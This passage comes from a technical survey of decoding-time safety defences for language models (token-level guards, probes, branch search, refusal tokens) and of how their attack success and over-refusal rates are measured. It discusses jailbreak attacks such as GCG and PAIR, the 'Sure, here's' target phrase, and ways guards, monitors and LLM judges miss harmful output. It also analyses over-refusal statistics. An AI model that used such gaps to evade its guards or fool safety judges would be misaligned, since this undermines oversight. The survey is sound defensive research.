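The wait also excludes the guard's running time. The guard has 13 billion parameters and the writing model 7 billion, so the guard needs nearly twice as much computation per token even if it reads each token only once. A version that needs less computation stops checking after the first rollback and subtracts the unsafe model's logits for the rest of the answer. At full strength, its harmful rate was 3.5%, but quality fell to 45.4. Its reported wait of 39.9 tokens apparently excludes the rewrite.

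### Searching with fewer calls to the scorer

A system that writes several continuations at once can switch to a safer one without deleting anything the user has seen. SafeBeam ranks the continuations by the probability of a harmfulness tag, which the model must have learned in training. A separate guard can score continuations from any model, but it has to evaluate many partial texts. Qiu and colleagues designed SAFFRON-1 after finding that these evaluations made beam search less efficient than choosing among complete answers.

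An ordinary guard gives one score, R(text), each time it runs. To compare K possible next tokens, a₁ to a_K, after a partial text s, the system must run the guard K times to get R(sa₁) to R(sa_K). A search that keeps 32 partial texts and considers ten tokens for each needs 320 guard runs for every token of the answer.

SAFFRON-1's scorer, which the researchers call a multifurcation reward model, reads s once and gives a list with one score for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for token a estimates R(sa), so the same search needs only 32 runs. For each training text, the researchers compare one entry at each position with the guard's actual score:

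L = (M(s)ₐ − R(sa))²

Here M(s)ₐ is the estimate for the token a that came next. The other entries have no target at that position, so the researchers don't have to score thousands of other possible continuations. Most estimates were within 1 point of the guard's score on a scale from −10 to 10.

A token that never appears in the training data gets no such correction, so its score could be anything. SAFFRON-1 therefore forbids these tokens. The researchers mention non-English tokens as an example, so the rule could prevent answers in languages that the training data lacks.

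At each step, SAFFRON-1 takes the likely next tokens, using top-p sampling's rule, and keeps the partial texts with the best safety scores. It also stores the computation for shared beginnings only once. With equal computation and a harmful opening of ten tokens, the ASRs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
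| Beam search with a guard | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best of several complete answers | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing one. SAFFRON-1 needed around 60 trillion arithmetic operations to reduce the attack success rate to about 40%, while the best alternative needed around 190 trillion.

SAFFRON-1 searches efficiently, but its attack success rate (ASR) of 40.9% is still high. Keeping more partial texts lowers the ASR with diminishing returns, from 82.7% with one to 38.2% with 32 and 33.6% with 64. Like SafeBeam, SAFFRON-1 has no rule for refusing, so it depends on the model generating a safe continuation.

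The answers had at most 32 tokens, too few to show whether longer answers stay safe. The researchers judged quality only from selected examples. These were more varied than the stock refusals of another method, but one included the odd self-description "a professional ethics enthusiast". The search considers only likely tokens but selects among the resulting texts by safety score alone, so it may produce odd wording even for harmless requests. A model with a different vocabulary also needs a new scorer.

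### Predicting where a chunk will lead

A probe on the model's internal states can replace a separate scorer. The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* uses states from three layers to compute a risk score at every token. It adds less than 0.5% to the time between tokens because the language model has already done most of the computation.

Training such a probe is difficult because most datasets label only complete responses. If a response gives 100 harmless tokens and then 20 harmful ones, labelling all 120 as unsafe teaches the probe to raise false alarms. The researchers therefore weight each token's loss by the probe's own estimate of its risk, pₜ:

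wₜ = exp(βpₜ/T) / Σᵤ exp(βpᵤ/T)

With β = 1 and T = 0.2, a token with an estimated risk of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a risk of 0.1, so the harmless beginning of an unsafe response has little influence on training. In a safe response, the same rule concentrates training on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm. Early in training, when the estimates are all similar, β is close to 0 and all tokens count about equally.

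The researchers tested the timing of the scores on 210 hand-checked examples, many with a long harmless passage before the harmful text. The chance that a harmful token scored higher than a harmless one was 96.0%. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard that also checks text as it appears, reached 89.0%. On ordinary questions from five datasets, the probe wrongly flagged an average of 0.01% of responses.

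The score can also rise before any harm appears. The researchers took 500 harmless answer openings, recorded the score at the last token of each and had the model continue each one eight times. An independent guard model classified about 2% of the continuations as unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43% in the highest-scoring group.

They then simulated a search that uses this warning. They chose 16 beginnings that could lead to either safe or unsafe answers, wrote 24 chunks of 64 tokens after each, and continued every chunk eight times. The table shows how many of the remaining continuations were unsafe after they removed the chunks with the highest scores:

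| Chunks removed | Unsafe, random removal | Unsafe, removal by SingProbe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 50% | about 76% | 53% |
| 90% | about 76% | about 22% |

The 53% is about as low as possible. If 76 of 100 chunks are unsafe, removing 50 leaves at least 26 unsafe chunks among the other 50, or 52%. The 22% is less impressive, since a perfect ranking would leave almost no unsafe chunks. The probe identifies the worst chunks well but is less reliable at identifying the safest few.

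The starting rate of 76% is puzzling, because the researchers had chosen beginnings for which only three to five of eight continuations were unsafe. They sampled 24 distinct chunks for each beginning, so repeated refusals may have counted only once. The results show that the ranking works, but they cannot be used to predict how much safer a product would become, because the test covered only 16 beginnings, all chosen because they produced both safe and unsafe continuations.

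### Adding up risk along the whole path

A single alarming word can make a harmless answer look risky for a moment. In Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, the example is a question about how to kill a process in Linux. Their system, SEAT, writes four answers in parallel and tracks the risk of each over time, using SAFFRON-1's scorer. At every step it adds up the probability that the next token is unsafe:

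Uₜ = Σᵥ p(v)(1 − s(v))

Here p(v) is the probability of token v and s(v) is its safety score, converted to a number between 0 and 1. SEAT then combines this with the earlier risk:

Rₜ = ρRₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)Uₜ

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and both U and R have settled at 0.05. The table compares one risky step with risk that continues:

| Step | U, one risky step | R, one risky step | U, continuing risk | R, continuing risk |
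|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A rule that refused whenever U passed 0.5 would stop both answers at once. The same limit on R would stop only the second, at the fourth step.

SEAT converts R into a safety score for each branch, meaning each of the parallel answers:

S = w₁ exp(−γ₁R) + w₂ exp(−γ₂(R − μ)/σ)

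The first term depends on the branch's own risk. The second compares that risk with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the branches. SEAT refuses only if every branch falls below a threshold, and otherwise returns the branch with the highest score.

On Vicuna, SEAT's attack success rate was between 0% and 6% for four kinds of attack. It wrongly refused 3% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest and 9% of those in OR-Bench. SafeDecoding had similar attack success rates but wrongly refused 62% and 100% of these questions, respectively. On Llama 2, SEAT's attack success rates were 2% to 8%, and its false-refusal rates were 10% on XSTest and 26% on OR-Bench. Both models date from 2023.

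The comparison probably exaggerates SEAT's advantage, because Tan and colleagues counted false refusals by looking for refusal phrases. In Wang, Zhu and Cheng's test, that method would have more than doubled SafeDecoding's false-refusal rate. Six of the eight rival defences in Tan and colleagues' Llama 2 test also had a false-refusal rate of exactly 100% on OR-Bench, which suggests that the method counted too many answers as refusals. The low attack success rates are more credible. The main judge is the guard model that SAFFRON-1's scorer is derived from, but a separate Qwen3 judge also rated the answers as nearly harmless.

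Tan and colleagues removed parts of SEAT to see what each contributed on Vicuna:

| Version | ASR, four attacks | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0–6% | 3% | 9% |
| No comparison between branches | 2–10% | 41% | 65% |
| No comparison and no smoothing | 0–4% | 93% | 85% |
| Next-token probabilities ignored | 12–26% | 15% | 28% |
| No smoothing and no refusals | 64–82% | – | – |

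Smoothing cut false refusals from 93% to 41% on XSTest, and comparing the branches cut them to 3%. Part of the second drop follows from the formula, because at least one branch always has a risk at or below the mean. That branch's comparison term is at least 1, which makes it less likely that every branch falls below the threshold. The researchers left the other settings unchanged when they removed this term, and a new threshold might have avoided some of the extra refusals.

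The last row shows that choosing the safest branch achieves little by itself. Most of SEAT's protection comes from refusing when no branch is safe enough, an option that SAFFRON-1 lacks.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, for the same limit on false refusals, their upper bound on the ASR is lower with smoothing than with separate checks. This does not guarantee that the ASR itself is lower. The argument is similar to the one for averaging noisy measurements, but neighbouring tokens are likely to share scoring errors, which would reduce the benefit.

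SEAT's score R also reflects less of the path than the method's description suggests. With ρ = 0.8, the latest ten tokens account for 89% of R, and with ρ = 0.9, the highest value tested, the latest 20 account for 88%. Risk that builds up slowly over several paragraphs would mostly have faded from the score.

### Tokens, chunks or the whole path

Suppose that a 400-token answer turns harmful at token 101 and that each scorer recognises the harm at once. The table shows when each system could act. Its computation figures are rough estimates from the sizes of the models and the number of branches, where 1 is a single answer without a defence:

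| System | Text it scores | Could act at token | False alarms | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token, three verdicts | Latest 10 tokens | 103, if still checking | not reported | under 1.2 |
| SAFFRON-1, 32 partial texts | Each possible next token | every token, but cannot refuse | not reported | about 36 |
| SEAT, four branches | Path, mostly recent tokens | about 104 | 3% and 9% on alarming questions | about 4.6 |
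| CARE | Whole answer, every 20 tokens | 120 | not reported | at least 2.9 |
| SingProbe, 24 branches | Chunks of 64 tokens | 128, or earlier if the score predicts harm | 0.01% on ordinary questions | about 24 |

A system that acts later can still show the user less harmful text. CARE acts 17 tokens later than the classification token, but all 20 harmful tokens are still in its buffer at that point. If the guard misses them at token 120, it checks again at token 140, before the user sees any of them.

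Checking more often also increases false alarms. If each check had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, independently of the others, 20 checks would flag 2% of harmless answers and 400 checks would flag 33%. Requiring three unsafe verdicts in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent. But an alarming word stays in the classification token's ten-token window for ten checks, so a single word could produce all three verdicts. A larger window gives a word more context, but Li and Kim measured slower detection with larger windows.

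Running several branches takes much more computation than checking one answer. SEAT adds only modest time because a graphics processor can generate the branches in parallel. Requests in a mostly ordinary mix took 29.2 seconds on average, compared with 23.3 for the undefended model. Harmful requests took slightly less time than usual because SEAT refused them early.

An operator could avoid most of this computation by having the model generate one answer, monitoring it with a probe, and rewriting only when the probe flags a problem. CARE accepts any guard, so a probe like SingProbe's could replace the 13-billion-parameter model and check every token in the buffer with almost no extra computation. Neither paper tests this combination.

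## How are these methods tested, and how far can the results be trusted?

In a safety test, researchers usually give the model a fixed list of requests and have an LLM judge sort its responses into categories such as "harmful" or "refusal". They then publish the share of responses in each category. The list, the judge and how the shares are calculated can each change the results by more than the gap between two rival methods.

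### What the test sets contain

Researchers measure attack success rates (ASRs) using lists of harmful requests such as HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), HarmBench's creators used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of major AI companies into guidelines, then wrote requests that would break laws or norms. They removed any with a plausible innocent purpose. The 400 requests have a median length of 17 tokens. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes AdvBench, from 2023, as a set of 520 harmful instructions.

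Some requests that safety tests count as harmful are not clearly harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined another set, whose 160 requests supposedly broke AI companies' policies. One asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that rightly answers those two still gets a higher attack success rate (ASR).

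Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these, including a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. PHTest covers harmless requests on controversial or dangerous subjects, and Maini and colleagues drew 300 from it. For *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote ordinary instructions so that one or two words sounded violent or criminal. Without strict limits, it packed violent words into every request or changed what the user was asking for.

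Tests of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K, show whether a defence has damaged a model's knowledge or reasoning, but not whether the model refuses too often. Beyer and colleagues complain that many papers on defences report results only from tests of general ability.

A model that has only been pretrained needs a different kind of test, because it continues texts and has not yet learned to answer requests. Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into the beginnings of texts. For example, "Write an insulting review of my neighbour's singing" might become "My neighbour's singing is so bad that". The model can pass by continuing the text harmlessly, without refusing.

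### How a judge turns responses into a rate

Maini and colleagues used HarmBench's judge, a language model that takes the harmful request and the response and outputs "yes" or "no". Under its instructions, a response that merely discusses the harmful behaviour doesn't count as a "yes", and if the request was for a program, the response must contain actual code. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of responses labelled "yes".

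The results depend heavily on the instructions given to the judging model. Peng and colleagues, who developed MOSAIC, had GPT-5 decide whether each response answered the request with specific and relevant information. A vague or garbled response would fail that test, so it could count as a successful refusal of a restricted request.

Researchers check judges by comparing their labels with people's. Si and colleagues reviewed 2,540 labels from their own judge and found 97.5% correct. The figure was 99.6% for unsafe answers, 98.9% for refusals and 94.7% for safe and useful answers. This is a large check with a good result, but the paper does not break the errors down by the model that wrote the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show why that matters. If α is the true ASR, r the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts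 as harmful, then on average:

measured ASR = rα + f(1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the measured rates differ by 14 points. The values of r and f below follow from their other figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses caught (r) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses counted as harmful (f) | 16% | 30% |
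| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

False positives matter most when a defence works well. With a true ASR of 1%, r = 90% and f = 5%, the measured ASR would be 5.9%, and most of the attacks counted as successful would be false positives. Researchers who know r and f for each system can correct the result by solving the equation for α, but few papers report these rates.

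### When judges disagree

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and used two common judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, to label 5.27 million responses. StrongREJECT's judge is stricter and gave lower attack success rates throughout. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge may affect how models rank.

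They also reanalysed a published comparison of two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the judge had underrated both models, Claude by more than o1. Human graders rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, and a gap that large would arise by chance 38% of the time.

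A response's style also affects how judges rate it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes in style could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. This is a particular problem for decoding methods because they change how a model writes. Beam search produces more repetitive text, and the CARE system leaves apologies in the middle of its answers. Part of a drop in ASR may therefore come from judging errors caused by the new style.

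The accuracy of LLM judges also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting violence. Using several judges helps only partly. Si and colleagues took a majority vote of three guard models after noticing that a single one made mistakes. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that even carefully chosen panels remained sensitive to superficial features, and that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to them.

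Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. If the judge is wrong about 5 of the 100, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so a check of this size can detect only large biases.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

A model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0% but earns only half marks on Si and colleagues' Constructive Safety Score. Each response to a test request earns 0 points if it is unsafe, 1 if it is a refusal, and 2 if it is safe and useful. For n responses with points s₁ to sₙ, the score as a percentage is:

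100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / 2n

Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Safe and useful | Refusals | Unsafe | ASR | Constructive Safety Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Cautious | 10 | 88 | 2 | 2% | 54 |
| Talkative | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 85 |

The safest model by ASR comes last on the Constructive Safety Score. Under this score, one unsafe answer plus one useful answer counts the same as two refusals. That may be reasonable when the requests are for rude jokes, but not when they are about weapons. Papers that use the score should therefore also report the share of unsafe answers.

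Si and colleagues also used a second measure, the CoSA score. It multiplies each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer is safe and −1 if it is unsafe, then takes the average. These are some of their results on six sets of mostly harmful requests:

| Model | Safe answers | Helpfulness | CoSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.6% | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Magic-token model, constructive mode | 97.4% | 0.224 | 0.197 |
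| TinyR1-Safety-8B, constructive mode | 96.7% | 0.239 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8% | 0.497 | 0.011 |
| TinyR1-Safety-8B, general mode | 62.4% | 0.550 | −0.059 |

The three safest models appear in exactly the opposite order on the CoSA score.

The two combined scores can also rank models differently. On HarmBench, the magic-token model scored higher than the original Qwen3-8B on the Constructive Safety Score (96.0 against 60.3) but lower on the CoSA score (0.029 against 0.034), probably because the two scores define usefulness differently. An answer that steers the user towards something safe gets full marks on the Constructive Safety Score but almost nothing on the CoSA score, whose helpfulness part depends only on whether the answer does what the user asked.

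### One attempt or many

An attack success rate (ASR) can mean the chance that one attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of several does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because an earlier study compared an attack that allowed 392 responses per request with one that allowed a single response. The study reported ASRs of 89% and 31%, respectively, and concluded that the first attack was more effective. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama 2, the ASR for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

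Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam) gives the same answer each time a request is repeated. Sam and colleagues compared it with the average of five sampled answers, which estimates an attacker's chance of success in one attempt. If that chance were 23% for every request, an attacker with five attempts would succeed 73% of the time against sampling. The actual figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty. Even so, the published comparison probably understates SafeBeam's advantage against people who try again.

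### Answers that the tag cuts short

Sam and colleagues use a separate category, "shortcircuit", for answers that end when the harmfulness tag appears. This helps researchers see what the tag does, but if the tag ends the answer to a harmless question, the user still doesn't get an answer.

Suppose SafeBeam answers 270 of 300 harmless requests, refuses 15 and cuts off its answers to the other 15. The over-refusal rate is 5% if researchers put the cut-off answers in a separate category, 5.3% if they leave them out, and 10% if they count them as refusals. The 10% figure is the best guide to a live service, where the operator would replace a cut-off answer with a standard refusal. On harmful requests, a cut-off answer is a success only if nothing harmful came before the tag.

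The judge's instructions in Maini and colleagues' appendix describe the tag with the word "harmful", but the tag in the training data has "unsafe" in the same place. If this is more than a misprint, the judge may have put some cut-off answers in the wrong category.

Rates that leave out refusals can mislead as well. Sam and colleagues, for example, found that earlier tagging made SafeBeam's answers helpful more often, but they counted only the requests that the model did not refuse. If a model gives 80 helpful answers, 15 unhelpful ones and 5 refusals, 84% of its answers are helpful. If it then refuses ten of the requests it had answered unhelpfully, that share rises to 94%, although no answer has improved.

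### How much could be chance

A test uses a sample of all the requests that people might make, so its result has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n requests, the 95% margin is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an over-refusal rate of 5% on 300 requests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1,800 requests.

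The formula fails when the measured rate is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. A simple rule is that if an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. With no refusals in 300 requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as 1%.

Comparing two models is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. For example, o1 answered about 232 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance 12% of the time.

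Comparing two models request by request can reveal a difference that the totals from a small test would miss. Suppose model A refuses 15 of 300 harmless requests and model B refuses 24. The totals alone do not show a reliable difference. But if B refused the same 15 requests as A and nine others, all nine disagreements point the same way, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. Papers rarely include the results for each request, so readers usually can't make this calculation.

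Small samples are still common. Beyer and colleagues list tests with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, the smallest from earlier work by their co-author Xhonneux. They also note that small tests need far fewer resources and can be enough when the effect is large. SafeBeam's main result, a 14.7-point fall in ASR after benign fine-tuning, is a large effect. Even with 300 requests, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A larger test would not remove bias in the judge or in the choice of baseline.

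Results can also vary by chance from one training run to another. *HARC* (2026) reports similar results from three training runs of its own method, but only one run of each competing method.

### Requests the model has seen before

Benchmark prompts gradually end up in training data. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a set of 2,000 harmful training examples includes 250 from AdvBench, 135 from HarmBench and 42 from JailbreakBench. The harmless examples include 376 from PHTest and 103 from XSTest. Anyone who trains a monitor on this data needs other requests to test it fairly.

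In the same paper, the median refusal rate of the models tested was 94% on harmful requests similar to the training examples, 65% on reworded ones and 5% on ones framed to persuade. A high score on a well-known list is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles the same subjects in other words.

The *HARC* researchers sensibly searched for exact copies of test requests, but such a search cannot detect shared phrasing. Beyer and colleagues found signs of this kind of overlap when they measured how likely various models were to begin a reply to a harmless request with "Sure, here's", the phrase that most published attacks aim for. Several safety-trained models were extremely unlikely to use it, probably because their training data had used similar phrases. Such models look robust against attacks that aim for those words but may be weaker against others.

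Peng and colleagues wrote 3,000 new requests because they thought the usual benchmarks overlapped too much with the training data of mainstream models. Using new requests solves this problem for the original Llama models. But the researchers produced the 1,800 training requests and the 600 test requests by the same procedure, so they tested MOSAIC on wording much like that in its training data.

### Attackers who know the defence

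Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks, but real attackers can study the defence and change their approach. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist the GCG attack. It also resisted similar attacks with the same goal, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. Image recognition research had the same problem for years, with new defences often failing soon after publication. Progress lasted longer once researchers designed attacks specifically for each defence.

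In an adaptive test of a language model, the tester knows how the defence works, attacks the complete system, including its decoding rule, and counts an attack as successful only if the user would see harmful text. The reset token is one of the few methods in the earlier sections that have been tested this way. SafeBeam was also attacked, but the attack did not target its tag filter.

A programming mistake can weaken even a standard attack. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a single invisible whitespace token lowered GCG's ASR against Llama 2 from 91% to 63%. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable versions of the same attack. A defence that appears to lower the ASR by ten points may therefore have been tested against a weaker version of the attack.

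Attack programs should use only text that a user could type, but Beyer and colleagues found that a widely used program fails to exclude special tokens added to a model's vocabulary later. Harmfulness tags and reset tokens can be such additions, so the test might include attacks that are impossible in a real service.

### Small models and unequal computation

Maini et al. and Sam et al. tested SafeBeam only on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Peng et al. used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and list model size as a limitation. A small model may comply with a harmful request but write too badly for the judge to count the answer as a successful attack. In one example from Maini et al., a 1.7-billion-parameter model's plan for an abusive campaign names the same target audience twice in one sentence. A larger model that was equally likely to comply could do more harm and have a higher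 measured attack success rate (ASR).

SafeBeam also used far more computation than ordinary sampling in Sam and colleagues' comparison. If it tried ten next tokens for each of its ten beams, the same computation could produce about 100 sampled answers, and the system could return the one with the lowest tag probabilities. This might do better, as choosing among complete answers did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

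### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers first define exactly what they want to measure, then make sure that both rates measure it. For SafeBeam, a fair test could look like this:

| Held constant | In practice |
|---|---|
| Model | The same weights, trained with tags, for every decoding method |
| Computation | As many model runs for sampling as for SafeBeam |
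| Requests | The same new requests, with results published for each one |
| Answers | Complete answers, with no cut-off at 256 tokens |
| Attacker | The same number of attempts and full knowledge of each method |
| Judge | The same judge, with error rates checked by hand for each method |
| Over-refusal | Rival methods adjusted until they refuse as many harmless requests as SafeBeam |

The last row is easy to overlook, but it matters because almost any method can lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing more. Comparing methods at the same false-alarm rate can change the conclusion. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* reports that monitors reading a model's internal states had no advantage over the model's own behaviour when compared this way.

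## How much usefulness is lost as refusals rise?

To compare methods at the same over-refusal rate, researchers need to adjust how readily a model refuses. They usually change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain the model. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to adjust the model's refusal rate after training.

### Adjusting the refusal rate after training

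Jain and colleagues put a special token at the start of every training answer: a refuse token before refusals and a respond token before other answers. The trained model therefore predicts one of the two before it writes anything else. The system refuses if:

p(refuse token | request) > T

The operator chooses the threshold T. If the refuse token has a probability of 0.3, the system refuses when T is 0.1 and answers when T is 0.5. Testing a new threshold is quick because the system needs only the probabilities for the first token, not a whole answer.

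The researchers started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should turn down. Only one of CoCoNot's five categories concerns safety:

- **Safety:** requests for dangerous or offensive content
- **Humanizing:** requests that treat the model as a person, such as questions about its feelings
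- **Incomplete:** requests with missing information or a false premise
- **Indeterminate:** questions with no settled answer
- **Unsupported:** tasks the model cannot do, such as looking up today's news

A refusal here can be more useful than an answer. Asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model correctly replied at a low threshold that H. G. Wells wrote it, but at a high threshold it replied that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

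The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. An LLM judge sorted the responses, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels on about 91% of a sample of 150. Lowering T moves the model along a curve on which correct and false refusals rise together. Two points on that curve are:

| Setting | Correct refusals | False refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no threshold | about 93% | 13.3% | 0.940 |
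| T = 0.1 | about 96% | 22.8% | 0.938 |

The correct-refusal rates can be calculated from the other two columns. The lower threshold adds 36 false refusals and about 28 correct ones, yet F1 hardly changes. An operator therefore cannot use F1 to choose between the settings, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

The token also does not fully control what follows it. The model answered in 29 of 1,048 cases after a refuse token and refused in 46 of 323 cases after a respond token. Some of these mismatches were reasonable, as when the model said it had no personal opinion on climate change and then summarised the science.

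### Training on harmless near-misses

CoCoNot also has about 1,000 training examples of requests that resemble the ones to refuse but deserve an answer. Adding them reduced false refusals more than adding the token did:

| Training data | Token | False refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | no | 1.3% | 0.644 |
| With refusals | no | 31.8% | 0.900 |
| With refusals | yes | 32.9% | 0.914 |
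| With refusals and near-misses | no | 18.2% | 0.918 |
| With refusals and near-misses | yes | 13.3% | 0.940 |

The token slightly increased false refusals without near-misses but reduced them by about a quarter with near-misses, even before anyone set a threshold. The benefit varies between models. In Llama 3.1, the token cut false refusals from 19.1% to 11.4%, but in a Mistral model they rose from 12.1% to 14.5%.

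Training a model to refuse questions on one subject can also make it refuse questions on others. Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, and it began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding one similar but answerable question to the training data for every refusal, such as a question about a dated event in the past, prevented this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) found that fine-tuning only on refusals made models refuse nearly all harmful requests but also many harmless ones.

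### Separate tokens for separate reasons

Lowering a single threshold makes the model stricter about every kind of request. Jain and colleagues therefore trained another version with five refuse tokens, one for each category. When they set the threshold T to 0.1 for only the humanizing and indeterminate tokens, correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% for indeterminate ones. False refusals rose only slightly, from 11.6% to 11.9%.

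This control is limited because the categories overlap. A request for stock tips could count as humanizing, unsupported or unsafe, so suppressing the humanizing token often led the model to refuse for another reason. However, some evidence suggests that models separate the reasons internally. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identified separate patterns in models' internal states for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety. Adding either pattern generally increased refusals, by amounts that varied widely between model families.

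Later methods keep the adjustable refusal but often drop the special token. PACT, for example, writes its decision out in words. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) detects stock responses from the first step of generation, without a hand-made list of refusal words. *Steering to Say No* (2026) changes the internal state of models that read images so that they refuse questions outside a chosen subject.

### Where to set the threshold

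The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and B the cost of refusing a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Refusing is better when:

pH > (1 − p)B, which means p > B/(B + H)

| Cost of a harmful answer | Refuse when p exceeds |
|---|---|
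| Same as a wrongful refusal (H = B) | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% |
| 19 times as high | 5% |
| 999 times as high | 0.1% |

If H is 19 times B, the operator should refuse a request that has only a 6% chance of being harmful, even though about 94% of refusals of such requests would be mistakes.

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested calibration by comparing the predicted refusal rate with how often the model refused, not with how often it should have refused. Even a perfect match would therefore not make the token's probability a measure of harm. The average gap between the predicted and actual rates was 0.27, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduced it to 0.23.

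Calibration can also fail when the mix of requests changes. In the CoCoNot test, 73% of requests call for a refusal. Suppose a token is perfectly calibrated on that test, and an operator uses it on a service where only 1% do. If the two kinds of request otherwise look the same as before, the odds have to be corrected:

new odds = old odds × (0.01/0.99) / (1,000/379) ≈ old odds × 0.0038

A token probability of 50% now means a 0.4% chance that refusal is right. To refuse once the true probability reaches 5%, the operator would have to set the threshold T to about 0.93. Setting T to 0.05 would cause a large number of wrongful refusals.

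The harm from a refusal or a harmful answer is harder to estimate than the probability of either. It also varies by subject, which is another reason for separate tokens. The user loses an answer when the model refuses, while the public and the provider bear most of the risk from a harmful answer.

B also depends on what the user gets instead of a full answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 hands flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that being sent to Opus about 5% of the time is acceptable, because the practical alternative was to have only Opus. If a weaker answer loses the user a fifth as much usefulness as a refusal, the 5% threshold for flagging falls to about 1%. A provider with a good substitute can therefore justify flagging more requests.

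### What SafeNudge costs in ordinary tasks

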